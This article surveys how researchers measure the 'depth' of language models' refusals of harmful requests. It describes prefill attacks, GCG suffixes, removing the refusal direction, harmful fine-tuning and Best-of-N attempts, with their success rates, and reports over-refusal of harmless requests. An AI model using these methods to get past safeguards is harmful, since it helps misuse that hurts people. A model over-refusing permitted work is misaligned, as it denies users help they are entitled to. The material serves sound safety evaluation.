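# Measuring refusal depth: how far a language model's refusal of harmful requests holds across token positions and prompt variants

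## What a refusal is, and what its depth means

Refusal depth is how well a language model's refusal of a harmful request holds up when someone starts the answer for the model or rewords the request. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with, say, a burglary or a weapon, and the models usually do when a user asks plainly. But the same model may comply if someone has already written the first words of its answer, or if the request comes in a different form. Researchers have tried to measure refusal depth since at least 2024, but they have no standard metric, and several of their measures share a name but count different things.

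### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software that runs the model picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A response of 300 tokens takes 300 such steps, and each step depends on the request and on everything already in the response. Write $x$ for the request, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the response, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is then a product:

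$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A product can be very small because all its factors are fairly small or because one factor is very small. Most of the debate about depth is about which of these safety training causes.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, stresses that a conversation is also one long sequence of tokens. Control tokens mark where each message starts and stops. A group of tokens called the assistant header marks where the model's turn begins. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

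Developers usually start by training a model on a huge corpus of text, which produces a base model that can continue text of any kind. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, which produces the aligned model. Much of the research on refusal depth uses pairs such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Meta released both, so anyone can compare their probabilities at each token position.

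A prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of the model's response. The model continues from there, and the prefill depth is the number of tokens in that text. Prefilling has innocent uses. Hugging Face's example starts an answer with a fragment of structured data so that the model keeps to the format. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older Anthropic guide to its Claude models, recommended prefilling to skip preambles and keep a character consistent in role-play. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill it, but with commercial models the option depends on the provider. According to the October 7 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a prefill can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Outsiders may therefore be unable to run prefill tests on some closed models.

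Researchers mostly use a prefill to imitate a harmful answer that the model began by itself, but the model may notice that someone else inserted the text. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models notice this. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected prefills that went against its preferences in 9–35% of cases, with no false alarms. Some refusals after a prefill may therefore be reactions to tampering, and would be weak evidence of how the model would treat harmful text it wrote itself.

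### Refusing and fulfilling

A refusal is a response that gives no substantive help with a harmful request, whatever its wording. A fulfilment gives substantive help, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. Aligned models can respond to harmful requests in very formulaic wording. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

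But *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a paper on transferring safety behaviour from one model to another, describes models that open with a stock refusal phrase and then supply the harmful content, notably in some categories of fraud and privacy requests. Such a refusal lasts only a few tokens. The paper also reports polite refusals that contain none of the 22 phrases on its checklist.

A model that refuses everything would pass any test of depth. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the "refusal gap", which is the share of harmful prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that always refuses and a model that never refuses both score zero. When they applied standard safety training to a model and then ran it with reduced computation, it stayed safe only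 by also refusing 86.5% of harmless requests.

### Layers and activations

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens, and a final step turns the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation at that layer. With open weights, researchers can read activations and change them while the model is running.

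Researchers often read a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier that picks out a property such as harmfulness. To change the activations, they often use a refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Azizi and colleagues instead subtract the average over prompts the model complied with from the average over prompts it refused. When they removed this direction from Ouro-1.4B, a small model, its refusal rate on harmful prompts dropped from 95% to 13%.

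### Three axes

Depth can mean position in the response, or how far into a harmful answer the model can be and still turn back. A refusal is shallow in this sense if it fails after one harmful token, and deep if it returns after several hundred. Prefill tests and token-by-token comparisons of probabilities both measure depth in this sense.

Depth can also refer to the layers of the network, in which case researchers ask which layers recognise harm and which form the refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open base models to refuse, using three training methods, and tracked the refusal direction across layers. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with early layers recognising harmful content and layers from 16 onward carrying out the refusal. They also call a refusal "shallow" when it depends on a few components, and cite earlier work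 that attributes over 90% of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5% of neurons. This kind of shallowness is separate from depth across token positions, because a few neurons could be active at every position in a long response.

The remaining axis is variation in the request. A refusal is deep on this axis if it holds when the same harmful request comes as a role-play, in code, in another language or with a string of odd characters attached. Unlike token positions and layers, which are numbered, rewordings have no agreed scale for comparing how far a translation and a role-play are from the original. Researchers therefore choose a fixed set of variants and report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under a stated test condition. This rate depends heavily on the set chosen. One version of Llama-3.1-8B that Nguyen and colleagues trained had an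 attack success rate of 6.7% on StrongREJECT, which mixes direct requests with six kinds of disguise, and 45.3% on adversarial prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak.

It is also possible to compare two versions of one prompt directly. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) starts from a list of standard refusal openings $y_i$, such as "I'm sorry" and its counterparts in other languages, and scores each prompt by the opening that the model finds likeliest:

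$$\text{SLL}(x) = \max_i \frac{\log P(y_i \mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

Dividing by the length of the phrase in tokens keeps short phrases from scoring higher just because they are short. The paper's "drift" is the score for a cultural version of a prompt minus the score for a literal version, so a negative drift means the cultural version makes a refusal less likely to start. The measure varies the request but covers only the opening words of the response, so it would not detect a response that starts with a refusal and then complies.

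### A refusal one token deep

Suppose that a harmful request has exactly one harmful answer, $h$. Safety training has pushed the probability of its first token down to 0.001. Once that token is there, the rest of the answer follows with probability 0.95. The probability of the whole answer is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = 0.001 \times 0.95 = 0.00095$$

or less than one in a thousand. A tester who sends the request and reads the reply would rate this model as very safe. Yet all the protection sits in the first factor: with the first token prefilled, the model completes the harmful answer 95% of the time. The refusal is one token deep.

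Suppose a second model gives the same answer the same overall probability, but spreads that low probability evenly over the answer's 20 tokens. Each token then has a probability of about 0.706 given the ones before it, because $0.706^{20}$ is about 0.00095. Prefilling one token raises the chance of completion only to about 0.0013, and prefilling ten raises it to about 0.03. A tester cannot distinguish the two models by sending the plain request, however many times, and so needs a measure of how each model behaves after the first token.

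Harmful answers can be worded in countless ways, and their combined probability is what matters. Nobody can compute it exactly, so experimenters estimate it by sampling responses and counting the harmful ones. Qi and colleagues describe a limiting case, in which training sets the probability of the first harmful token to 0 but leaves the probability of everything after it at 1. The model never starts the harmful answer on its own, but always completes it if the first token is supplied.

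### Competing definitions

Qi and colleagues introduced the terms shallow and deep safety alignment. They call alignment shallow if it changes the base model's output probabilities mainly "over the very first few output tokens", just enough to produce a basic refusal. Deep safety alignment is a model's ability to recover from a harmful start. The probability of the rest of a harmful answer given its first $k$ tokens, $\pi(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\leq k})$, should stay low for every $k$, or at least up to a fairly large $k$.

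"Shallow" and "deep" are not quite opposites. "Shallow" describes the token positions where training changed the probabilities, while "deep" describes what the model does after a bad start. A model could differ from its base model at late positions, for instance in style, and still fail to recover from a bad start. Neither term has a threshold, so readers must decide how many tokens count as "few".

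Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a formal version with two conditions. Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of the training examples and $y_{:t}$ the first $t$ tokens of a response. An alignment is shallow if, for any tolerances $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2 > 0$, there are positions $t_2 \geq t_1 > 0$ such that

$$\text{KL}\left[p_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t})\right] < \varepsilon_1 \quad \text{for } 0 \leq t < t_1$$

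$$\left\| p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) - p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) \right\| < \varepsilon_2 \quad \text{for } t > t_2$$

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Alignment training has changed the model's behavior on the opening tokens, but beyond $t_2$ the aligned model behaves almost like the base model. Lyu and colleagues expect the aligned model to continue a harmful prefix longer than $t_2$ with more harmful text.

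The definition is looser than its name suggests because it doesn't require $t_2$ to be small. A model would also qualify if the effect of its training lasted for the first 2,000 tokens and then faded. For any response of limited length, one can meet the second condition by placing $t_2$ past the end. The useful quantity is $t_2$ itself, which depends on the tolerance a researcher picks.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, instead define depth as a position in the response. Their generation depth $d$ is the number of response tokens after the user's prompt, with $d = 0$ immediately after the prompt. To test a model, they prefill the first $d$ tokens of a harmful answer, let the model continue, and look for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. This gives a refusal rate for each $d$. Because it needs no base model, this definition is the easiest of these to apply to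 a commercial system, as long as the system accepts prefills.

Other papers use "depth" for different quantities. In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), "safety depth" is the position in the training responses at which the model declines, and a designer chooses this position before training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely safety training has made each token of an unsafe response. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on models that reason before they answer, averages the KL divergence between the base and aligned models at each position.

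| Work | What counts as depth | What one needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | How far into a response training has changed the probabilities | Base model, aligned model, harmful answers |
| Lyu and colleagues | The position $t_2$ after which the aligned model nearly matches its base | The same, plus the training data and a tolerance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Number of response tokens in place when the model takes over | A model that accepts prefills, long harmful answers |
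| Kao and colleagues | Position of the refusal in training responses | The training data |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | Drop in log-probability of each unsafe token | Aligned and unaligned models, unsafe responses |
| *SAVeR²* | Average KL divergence at each position | Base and aligned models, a safety dataset and a general one |

Kao and colleagues base their mathematics on the assumption that a model never leaves a refusal once it has entered one. The apologise-then-help responses in *ALIGNBEAM* contradict that assumption, as does an experiment by Lyu and colleagues, who cut a refusal off at a random point, inserted a short harmful passage and let the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time with two widely used open models. They conclude that depth is an incomplete goal, because a model can keep refusing for many tokens and still be diverted later.

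*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) moves further from this meaning, calling a refusal shallow when surface wording triggers it without any deep understanding of malicious intent. The paper credits this finding to Qi and colleagues, but their experiments compare output probabilities and do not test what a model understands. A model could recognize the intent and still have a refusal only one token deep. The "shallow alignment hypothesis" in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, is broader still. It holds that some kinds of later training change refusals more readily than they change knowledge and reasoning. The survey concludes that the evidence is compatible with this hypothesis in selected models, but insufficient to show that such training affects only style.

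Papers disagree on whether more depth is better. *SAVeR²* aims for a divergence that stays high throughout the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately keeps the intervention early. Its model first writes an assessment and then a decision that governs the rest of the response, and the divergence fades after the decision. This design would look fairly shallow on a token-by-token measure, but *ShallowDefend* presents the early concentration as an advantage.

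### Deep on one axis, shallow on another

A model can recognise harm without refusing. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that in small open models, a probe on the request detected harm about as strongly when a prefill had led the model to comply as when the model refused. Zhang and colleagues inserted a new assistant header partway through harmful answers and trained a probe on the header's activations. The probe detected nearly all of the harmful answers up to 2,500 tokens in, far beyond the point where the same models had stopped refusing on their own.

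Azizi and colleagues study how refusal changes with depth in layers, using recurrent-depth models. These run one block of layers repeatedly, so an operator can reduce processing without changing the weights. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version of Ouro-1.4B with extra reasoning training, normally runs the block four times. With two loops, its probe for harmfulness worked as well as before and its score on school maths problems fell from 77.5% to 69.2%, while the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. With one loop, the probe kept 96% of its above-chance performance and the refusal gap shrank to 16% of its full value, though only 98 of the 260 answers to harmful prompts were coherent enough to score. The result may not hold for ordinary models. The team also cut an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, down to fewer layers, but it could barely solve a maths problem at any reduced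 setting, so they couldn't make the comparison.

The position and request axes overlap more, but only partly. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a refusal follows a harmful beginning. Attack success with prefills of 5 to 40 tokens fell from 42–57% to below 5%. On the same set of harmful instructions, the success of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string to the request, fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Even this smaller drop may overstate how much the training helps against changes to the request. GCG typically searches for a string that makes the model open with an agreeable phrase, so it partly resembles a prefill. The training could well give less protection against a rewording that does not work through the opening words.

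Spreading a refusal across layers doesn't guarantee that it holds across requests. In the Llama and Qwen models that Nguyen and colleagues trained on worked-out safety reasoning, the refusal direction grew gradually through the network. In those trained with ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it peaked in the middle layers. Yet WildJailbreak attacks succeeded less often against the ORPO models, at rates of 21.8% for Llama and 18.8% for Qwen, compared with 45.3% and 36.6% for the models trained on reasoning. The ORPO training set was put together differently, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

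## How responses are scored as refusals

Attack success rate and every other behavioural measure of refusal depth depend on how a person or program labelled each response. Labelling errors can make a refusal look deeper or shallower than it is, and two papers that define refusal differently can report different depths for the same model.

### Four ways to label a response

Phrase matching needs the least computation. A script counts a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Researchers can instead use an "LLM judge", a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o that is shown the request and the response and asked whether the response helps. They can also fine-tune a judge by training a model, often a small one, on examples that people have already labelled. Human annotation is the standard for checking the other methods, but it is slow. For *SORRY-Bench*,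 a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) spent about 50 hours labelling 7,040 responses.

They also count a response as a refusal unless it gives substantive help, so nonsense and replies that only repeat the request are refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, also score a response by the help it gives, regardless of whether it claims to comply or refuse, but they add a middle category for partial compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge written instructions for labeling difficult cases, with a separate "ambiguous" label for replies that only ask for clarification.

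### Responses that are hard to label

Phrase matching labels a response as a refusal if it opens with an apology, even when the model then helps. Judges do better when instructed to ignore disclaimers, but they still make mistakes. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a model wrote a requested tweet calling climate change a hoax, then added a note disowning it. Their fine-tuned judge labelled the response a refusal, while the human label was fulfilment.

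Scoring methods can also make the opposite error and count a response as a fulfilment when it gives no real help. Phrase matching does this with any text that lacks a stock refusal phrase, even gibberish. Xie and colleagues' judge did it when a model, asked for a website promoting eating disorders, outlined an ordinary wellness site with tips on balanced meals. They suspect that the detailed list format misled the judge. General-purpose judges can also be too strict. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 responses on which three judges disagreed. In 134 of them, Claude Haiku alone had chosen "unsafe", often because the response discussed a harmful topic at length. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* addresses this problem by counting on-topic text without actionable specifics as a refusal.

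The scoring of late refusals matters most for measuring depth, because a model that recovers from a harmful start is refusing late. If a model writes three paragraphs of usable instructions and then declines to continue, a script that searches the whole response will find a refusal, while one that checks only the opening will find a fulfilment. Under Xie and colleagues' definition, this response is a fulfilment because the model has already helped, but it would be a refusal if the model had stopped after one sentence with no useful content. In their training and restoration tests, Latif and colleagues cut long texts to the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters before judging, so the judge could miss harmful content in the middle. In prefill tests, researchers must also choose whether to show the judge the prefill. A judge that reads it along with the continuation may count harmful text supplied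 by the researcher against the model.

Human annotators also disagree, mostly about partial help. In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing multimodal models, two annotators often differed on whether a response complied fully, but agreed more when partial compliance counted as compliance. Li and colleagues' two coders agreed on whether the model had complied in all 100 responses, but they had developed the rules together over three rounds of practice, and only 4% of the responses in the full study were partial compliance. High human agreement may therefore reflect shared training and few borderline cases.

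### How well judges agree with people

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Of the 7,040 human labels in *SORRY-Bench*, 69.6% were refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would be right about 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the judge that always answers "refusal" scores 0. Xie and colleagues report kappa as a percentage. The table shows five of their 2024 results, including those for two classifiers that other groups had built for safety work. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

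| Judge | Kappa | Refusals labelled correctly | Fulfilments labelled correctly | Fulfilment rate it would report if the true rate were 30.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 37% | 74.5% | 65.9% | 38% |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 97.2% | 48.5% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 61% | 73.8% | 97.7% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 27% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 81% | 91.1% | 93.4% | 35% |

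Phrase matching classifies about 72% of responses correctly, hardly better than always answering "refusal". The spread in the last column is a bigger problem for anyone comparing papers, because the same responses could yield a fulfilment rate of 17% or 48% depending on the classifier. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its kappa to 75%. Some small general-purpose models did far worse because they often reacted to the unsafe instruction and declined to give a verdict.

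The fine-tuned model had an advantage because its training set contained other responses to the same 440 instructions. It may do worse on other requests. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the same judge on 32 models' responses to 631 requests for toxin designs. They estimate that the judge's errors moved their final harm rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. That rate also depends on whether the output is biologically plausible and predicted to be toxic, so the estimate is weak evidence of how accurate the judge's labels are.

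Newer general-purpose judges do well on fairly ordinary responses. Li and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.86 for GPT-5.5 on 100 examples. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether the response is a refusal and whether it gives usable harmful content. The kappas against one human annotator on 185 responses were 0.91 and 0.86, respectively. A phrase detector in the same study labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the softer refusals.

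Responses to attacks are harder to score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four fine-tuned judges against 6,642 human labels, mostly on responses to attacks on open models. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than guessing. With plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on one model's responses and 58% on another's. But the annotators only saw responses that a different judge had flagged as harmful, and they rated just 22% of those as harmful. That filter removes nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to label, so the result is compatible with a kappa of 0.8 on an ordinary mixture. Still, judges can be weak on the responses that raise an attack success rate. Adding more judges may not help, since the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong on some requests.

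Comparisons made with one judge are safer than comparisons across papers. When Latif and colleagues had three judges label the same responses, Claude Haiku marked about 23% as unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%, but the judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. Judges don't always agree on how models compare. On the *SORRY-Bench* prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 and the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had similar unsafe rates under a Haiku judge, 5.5% and 5.7%. Under the benchmark's own judge, the fulfilment rate was 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.1% for Qwen.

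### Reasoning, final answers and missing answers

Some models write out their reasoning before a final answer, and the reasoning may contain harmful instructions even when the answer is a refusal. Latif and colleagues therefore use three scores. "Ans" covers only the final answer. "Any" combines separate verdicts on the reasoning trace and the answer:

$$h^{\text{Any}} = \max\{h(\text{trace}),\ a \cdot h(\text{answer})\}$$

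where $h$ is 1 if the judge finds substantive harmful help, and $a$ is 1 if the output contains a final answer. "Full" comes from a single verdict on the whole output. In one test of 1,600 outputs, 41 had an unsafe answer but a safe whole, although the rubric makes any output with harmful content unsafe. At least one label in each of those pairs must be wrong.

Outputs with no final answer also complicate scoring. VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 765 of 1,200 prompts (63.8%) from the AILuminate benchmark. The judge marked 140 of those answers (18.3%) unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe lowers the unsafe rate to 11.7% (140 of 1,200), even though the model refused no additional requests.

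The model had mostly got stuck in loops. Its unfinished outputs had a median length of about 58,000 characters, and 87% of them repeated a long passage at least three times. In these runs, the software always chose the most likely next token. When it chose tokens with some randomness, coverage rose to 97% on a smaller set of prompts.

Empty and blocked responses also complicate the scoring of commercial systems. GPT-5.5 returned nothing, or the provider blocked the exchange, on 211 of the 1,200 prompts. Latif and colleagues count these cases as safe, which gives an unsafe rate of 2.5%, compared with 3.0% among the responses that the judge read. Counting a block as safe is reasonable when assessing the whole product, but less so when measuring refusal depth, because a filter outside the model may have stopped the response.

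### Repeated sampling and temperature

A model can refuse a request on one try and fulfil it on the next. This variation depends mainly on the temperature $T$. The software divides the model's score $z_i$ for each token by $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities, so that $p_i \propto \exp(z_i/T)$. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

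Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For 18–28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all receive the same label. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen suggests one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The instability was concentrated in requests where the harm is debatable. By Larsen's threshold, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. The judge caused some of the label changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0.

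Even greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable, because small rounding differences on the hardware can change one token and then everything after it. Latif and colleagues ran the same greedy test twice on a retrained version of VibeThinker-3B. Its unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original model's in one run and 5.5 points lower in the other. With eight sampled responses per prompt, the difference between the two models shrank to 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

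Very high sampling temperatures make a model look safer than it is. At temperature 1.6, one OLMo 3 model's fulfilment rate on *SORRY-Bench* fell to zero because its output had degenerated.

Repeated sampling also makes judge errors more likely to affect the result if a test counts any single success. If a judge wrongly scores 1% of refusals as successful attacks, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 independent refusals is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

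Estimating how often a model refuses each prompt is more informative. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) collects 40 responses from each model to each prompt and looks for prompts that a model handles correctly about half the time. Prompts that every model always refuses cannot be used to distinguish between models.

### Small samples

Suppose that a model refuses 0 of 100 harmful requests after a prefill. Its true refusal rate could still be above zero. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate, given an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials:

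$$\frac{2n\hat p + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{z^2 + 4n\hat p(1-\hat p)}}{2(n + z^2)}$$

For a 95% interval, $z = 1.96$. When $\hat p = 0$, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{3.84}{103.84} \approx 0.037$$

If a test finds no refusals in 100 trials, the result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 3.7% at 95% confidence. The limit is 16% with 20 trials and 0.4% with 1,000. The same limits apply when a test finds no fulfilments, so an attack success rate of 0% on 20 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The interval is widest when about half the responses are refusals: 50 refusals in 100 trials give a range of about 40% to 60%.

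The calculation assumes independent trials, and ten responses to each of ten prompts are not 100 independent trials. Let $p_i$ be the chance of an unsafe response to prompt $i$, and $\bar h_i$ the share of unsafe responses among $K$ samples for that prompt. Latif and colleagues split the variance in two:

$$\text{Var}(\bar h_i) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

More samples per prompt shrink only the second term. The differences between prompts remain, and only more prompts will average them out.

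The interval doesn't account for labelling decisions either. VibeThinker-3B's unsafe rate was 18.3%, with an interval of 15.7% to 21.2%. Counting the missing answers as safe gave 11.7%, a larger change than sampling error would plausibly cause.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model refuses indiscriminately, so researchers also test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The share of these requests that a model refuses is its over-refusal rate. Ordinary harmless questions are a weak control because they lack the alarming words that can trigger a refusal. XSTest, a test suite from 2024, checks for this kind of exaggerated caution.

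Latif and colleagues' own experiment shows why the control matters. They retrained VibeThinker-3B to be safer, and its unsafe rate on whole outputs fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. They also tested the model on 32 harmless requests and found no unsafe responses, but their rubric counted a refusal as safe, so a model that refused all 32 would have had the same score. Nearly half of those requests had been in the training set. The retrained model still solved 92.5% of a set of maths problems, against 93.0% before, so it had not started refusing everything. However, maths problems don't look dangerous, and some of the safety gain could come from the model refusing more requests on sensitive topics, whether or not they are harmful. Latif and colleagues acknowledge this gap and name XSTest as the kind of test that would fill it.

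Over-refusal is also easier to label than fulfilment. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two judges from different model families and finds that they largely agree on over-refusal but differ substantially on harmful compliance. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges matched the main one on 94–95% of responses to harmless requests, but on only 85–91% of responses to harmful ones. A likely reason is that when a request is harmless, a judge only has to decide whether the model answered it, without also deciding how much harmful help is too much.

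The control for a prefill test is a harmless request whose answer has been prefilled in the same way. A model trained to refuse after a harmful answer has begun might also break off harmless answers midway, and a test without prefills would not detect this.

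## Token-by-token comparison of models before and after safety training

Scoring responses requires a judge, which can make mistakes. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the output probabilities of the base model and the aligned model. They give both models the same text and compute how much their next-token predictions differ at each token position. Plotting this difference against position shows where in a response training changed the model. Much of the evidence that alignment is only a few tokens deep comes from these plots.

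### Computing the curve

The researcher starts with a harmful request $x$ and a fixed, written-out answer $y$. At position $t$, both models receive the request and the first $t-1$ tokens of the answer, even if neither would have written them. The divergence at that position is a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_t(x, y) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

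$D_t$ is the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. The researcher averages $D_t$ over the requests and plots the average against $t$. The method takes little compute because one pass through each model gives the predictions at every position of an answer.

Suppose that the next token can only be one that starts a refusal or one that continues a harmful answer. At the first position, the aligned model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The divergence is

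$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.10} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.90} \approx 2.24 - 0.08 = 2.16 \text{ nats}$$

Ten tokens into the harmful answer, the aligned model gives 0.06 and 0.94, and the base model 0.05 and 0.95:

$$0.06 \ln\frac{0.06}{0.05} + 0.94 \ln\frac{0.94}{0.95} \approx 0.0109 - 0.0099 = 0.001 \text{ nats}$$

Safety training changed the first prediction greatly and the later one very little, so a curve through these two points starts high and falls almost to zero. People call this pattern shallow alignment.

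The divergence depends on which model comes first. With the base model first, it would be 3.20 nats at the opening position instead of 2.16, so values from papers that use different orders are not comparable.

### The early peak in Llama and Gemma

Qi and colleagues drew this curve for two pairs of models, Llama-2-7B with its chat version and Gemma-7B with its instruction-tuned version. They used the 330 harmful instructions of the HEx-PHI benchmark as requests and generated the answers with a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

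The uniform wording of the models' refusals fits this result. Llama-2-7B-Chat nearly always began with one of its two stock phrases, and 96.7% of the Gemma model's responses began with "I am unable". Safety training can produce such uniform refusals by changing the probabilities of very few tokens.

Qi and colleagues use the word "budget" loosely when they describe the pattern as most of the KL budget going to the first few tokens. The total divergence between two models' responses is a sum over positions, but each term is an average over text that the aligned model would write itself. The curve is measured on harmful answers that the aligned model would almost never write, so it shows where the models differ along those answers but gives little information about how the total divides across positions.

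Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Bill Yuchen Lin and others, who found that the difference between base and aligned models also fades over the course of a response outside safety contexts. Any chat training changes how a model opens a reply, and a base model may have had little training on the chat format. Part of the early peak would therefore probably appear on harmless requests too, and plotting the same curve for those requests would show how much.

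The same calculation can compare an aligned model with a version fine-tuned to be harmful. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and applied the calculation to text that the fine-tuned model wrote. The divergence was again largest in the first few tokens, so removing the refusals mostly changed the same positions that had differed from the base model. Six training steps raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

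### Making a base model open with a refusal

The curve shows where the change is, but not whether changing the opening would be enough to make a model safe. To test this, Qi and colleagues prefilled base models' responses with the first words of a refusal and let the models continue. Without a prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests. With each of five refusal openings, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The phrase "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate most for both models, while "I apologize" alone left about 14% of responses harmful.

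Without a prefill, the aligned Llama model had a rate of 0% and the aligned Gemma model 2.1%. So prefilling a few words gave the base models most of the apparent safety of the aligned ones. This is probably because pretraining text that starts by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it. Safety training could exploit this by making refusal openings more likely and leaving later token predictions unchanged.

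The experiment shows that such a shortcut exists, and the curve is the evidence that these models use it. The rates make the models look a little safer than they are. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so the rates exclude partial help and rambling, which base models are prone to. The drop in harmful responses is real, but it doesn't mean that the base models wrote coherent refusals.

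*ShallowDefend* repeats the experiment with models that state a decision before they reply. The researchers replaced the decision with "REFUSE" in 104 test conversations, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B that were instructed but not trained to state a decision. Every reply was safe. This is less surprising than the original result, since both models were chat models that already followed instructions.

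### Tokens that the base model still prefers

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that, for Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI requests, the divergence is about 1.8 at early positions and still about 0.5 at late ones. They interpret the decline as a sign of shallow alignment.

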